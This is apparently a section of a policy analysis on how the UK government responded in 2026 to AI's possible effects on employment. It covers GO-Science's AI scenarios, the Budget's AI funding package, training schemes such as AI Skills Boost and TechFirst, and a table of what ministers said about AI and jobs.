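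The most useful comparison is between the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, because AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs far less than a person, and most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, while demand for experienced experts holds up. The effect on employment depends on how firms choose to use AI and on what limits their use of it. Some of the obstacles to adoption that the government wants to remove may therefore be protecting jobs.

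The Transformation Economy scenario also raises a problem for Tomlinson's third argument, that embracing AI would keep the benefits in Britain. Adoption gets the highest possible score in this scenario, but much of the profit still goes abroad, because two American companies supply the leading systems and Britain has to rent computing power from elsewhere in Europe. Unemployed people also spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth AI would have brought.

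None of this is evidence that Transformation Economy will happen. GO-Science designed the scenario to be consistent, and different experts could have written one in which the profits went to Britain. But AI is progressing so fast that it would be unwise to plan only for the slow scenarios. In January, DSIT reported that the length of task an AI agent could complete was doubling about every seven months in areas such as coding. GO-Science cites figures from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, showing a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or one doubling about every three months. The figures cover software tasks that AI completes about half the time, so they don't show that it can do other office work equally well. Still, in November Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent on paid freelance projects, which suggests that the improvement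 extends well beyond software.

Madders asked in July whether the business department favoured any of the five scenarios. Blair McDougall, a minister there, talked about attracting investment and didn't choose one.

### The contingency plan for "unprecedented" losses

Narayan said at a Labour conference event on 28 September that drawing up a plan for severe disruption to the jobs market was one of his top priorities, and that the plan could include changes to labour policy and regulation. He seems to have been describing work in progress. Koopman based the article on these remarks and named no document, although the September headline about a contingency plan suggested that the government had gone further than scenarios.

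*AI Scenarios 2030* is the closest published document to a contingency plan, since GO-Science wrote it partly to help with contingency planning. But it describes an emergency and leaves out the government's response. A plan would have to specify how bad the job figures must get before ministers act, who receives help and how to pay for it.

Narayan said there was no evidence that AI had caused an overall fall in UK employment, but that the government had to "take seriously the possibility of an unprecedented impact". A technology company had told him that it was recruiting fewer people because it had automated some tasks, and he said "the actual net impact might not be fully captured" in the official figures.

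In March, Tomlinson had used almost the same example, a company that hires six or seven people instead of ten, to explain why there was little to fear. Narayan saw it as a reason to doubt the statistics. Employers' tax returns would show the smaller workforce, but not that AI was the cause.

### A new Prime Minister and Chancellor

In July 2026, before the contingency plan made headlines, Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, and John Healey replaced Reeves as Chancellor. At a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July, the chair, Liam Byrne, asked ministers for their advice to the incoming Prime Minister. He mentioned a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was worried about "unfettered tech boosterism" and too much dependence on the United States.

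That worry was more about who owns AI than how many jobs remain, and Healey's early announcements reflected it. At a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina at the end of August, he launched a contest for British suppliers, described in the government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Tomlinson stayed at the Treasury, and his additional role as Minister for Growth gave him more influence over AI policy than he had when he made the claim.

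Healey announced his main AI package on 24 October, four days before his first Budget. Days earlier, Barclays had revealed plans to cut 5,000 jobs, partly through AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*. The table combines Koopman's figure for the AI Economics Institute with the largest sums in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

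| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Detecting and countering biological threats | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million extra |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million extra over three years |

Security gets £415 million, about two-thirds of a package worth just over £600 million, while the AI Economics Institute gets less than 4 per cent. The total had passed £700 million by Budget day, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026).

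The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and how Britain should prepare. This is presumably the institute's whole annual budget once the new money arrives, because £23 million over three years averages a little under £8 million a year. The research might help prevent much larger costs. In the OBR's displacement scenario, the government borrows an extra £9 billion a year, about 900 times the research budget.

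The £10 million pays for research into what is happening to jobs, and helping people who lose them would need a separate budget. The small share of the package does not by itself show that the government has neglected workers, since laboratories cost more than economic research.

Healey said he shared working people's concerns and wanted an approach to AI "that doesn't leave workers behind". Like Reeves in March, he stated an aim for how people will fare, and he gave no view on the total number of jobs.

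Burnham's government also launched an AI Taskforce in July under the AI minister. Andrew Western, the work and pensions minister, mentioned it in a parliamentary answer explaining how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026). But he said its purpose was to drive overall AI strategy and unlock growth.

### Training and help for young people

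The largest programme is AI Skills Boost, which offers free AI courses to every adult in the UK. The government wants 10 million workers to have AI skills by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce. *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) called it the biggest national training effort since the Open University and said it had delivered 1.7 million courses by April.

Someone who takes three courses is counted three times, so the number of courses can exceed the number of workers trained. Western repeated the target in his November answer but gave no updated total. Neither he nor Kendall cited an evaluation of whether the courses had helped anyone keep a job, find one or earn more.

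McDougall told the committee that if training made 10 million people 1 per cent more productive, the economy would gain about £7.5 billion, or £750 per person. The 1 per cent was his assumption. If employers used the same gain to produce the same amount with fewer people, they would need about 100,000 fewer of those workers.

Courses in using AI are most likely to help people whose employers still need them. An office administrator who has lost a job to AI needs skills that another employer is short of, and these may have little to do with AI. Byrne told McDougall that Skills England, the agency responsible for matching training to the economy's needs, had told the committee earlier that day that what was needed was not yet in place. McDougall agreed but said there was progress. Only 57 per cent of recent apprenticeships were in occupations that the agency considers a priority, according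 to an earlier figure from Vickers.

Most of the other help is for young people:

- TechFirst, a £187 million scheme, aims to give a million young people technology and AI skills. That is £187 each, enough for some teaching but not for a career change. Kendall set a target for 40 per cent of them to be in the most disadvantaged schools.
- AI bootcamps in the north-west of England teach the basics of AI to school leavers who have few qualifications or none. Anyone who completes one gets a guaranteed apprenticeship. Kendall said the bootcamps would start in 2026 and spread across the country in 2027.
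- The Early Careers Jobs Alliance, which the Prospect leader Mike Clancy co-chairs, has an initial £20 million to work out how entry-level jobs are changing and how employers could redesign them. Its first report was due in the autumn.
- The Jobs Guarantee is developing new apprenticeships and AI placements, according to Western.

The guaranteed apprenticeship is the most practical of these measures because it comes with an employer. Tomlinson's three people need someone to hire them more than they need training.

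Guaranteed work could help them too, but they might wait a long time for it. In September 2025, Reeves announced guaranteed paid work for young people who had spent 18 months on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, without earning or learning. On those terms, someone who missed out on a job on the day of Tomlinson's interview and claimed straight away would not qualify until September 2027. Carsten Jung of IPPR asked Vickers who would provide and pay for the jobs, and whether they would be in industries with a future.

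People in mid-career get much less help. Neither Kendall's speech nor Western's answer mentions income support for adults who stop work to retrain, which the TUC and IPPR had asked for. Kendall announced more than £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, ten times the initial funding for the Early Careers Jobs Alliance. Part of this money pays for training, but its main purpose is to speed up adoption.

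On 8 July the employment rights minister, Kate Dearden, opened a consultation on one of the unions' concerns, the technology that employers use to track workers or make decisions about them. The options ranged from guidance to regulation. She told the committee that workers should have a say in how employers introduce AI. The unions wanted action on more than monitoring, however, and the consultation would not in itself oblige employers to talk to staff before automating their jobs.

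### What other ministers have said since March

A few days before Tomlinson's interview, an MP asked DSIT how it thought AI would affect employment over the next five years, the same period Tomlinson discussed. Narayan's reply on 30 March, within two weeks of the interview, was the first opportunity to repeat Tomlinson's claim. It mentions the January assessment and the training programme but makes no prediction (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later ministers were similarly cautious.

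| Date in 2026 | Minister | On AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Narayan | The government is "preparing for a range of possible futures" |
| 8 June | Kendall | AI could create more good jobs, but "some jobs are at risk" |
| 8 July | Dearden | The evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is "quite inconclusive" |
| 8 July | Narayan | "No signs of net job loss" in the UK |
| 28 September | Narayan | No evidence of an overall fall so far, but an "unprecedented impact" is possible |
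| 24 October | Healey | Britain's approach to AI "doesn't leave workers behind" |
| 30 November | Western | AI has the potential to drive "both job creation and displacement" |

No minister seems to have repeated or withdrawn the prediction that AI will not reduce jobs overall. Narayan came closest to repeating it, at a hearing in July, but he was describing what had happened so far. At the same hearing, Dearden more cautiously referred to a lack of clear evidence, which does not show that nothing has happened.

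Narayan also told the MPs that AI "feels very unlike some past technological advances". He meant that earlier technologies tended to favour well-paid, knowledge-based work and jobs often done by women, whereas those jobs now look the most exposed. He acknowledged that this assessment came from studies of what AI could do in theory, and that good evidence on its actual effects was lacking. The difference makes the precedent harder to apply, because the workers who may now have to adapt are those who did so most easily in the past, but it doesn't imply that total employment will fall.

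By October, Koopman reports, Narayan was warning that Britain must avoid repeating the painful transition workers went through in the industrial revolution, which Tomlinson had cited in March as reassurance.
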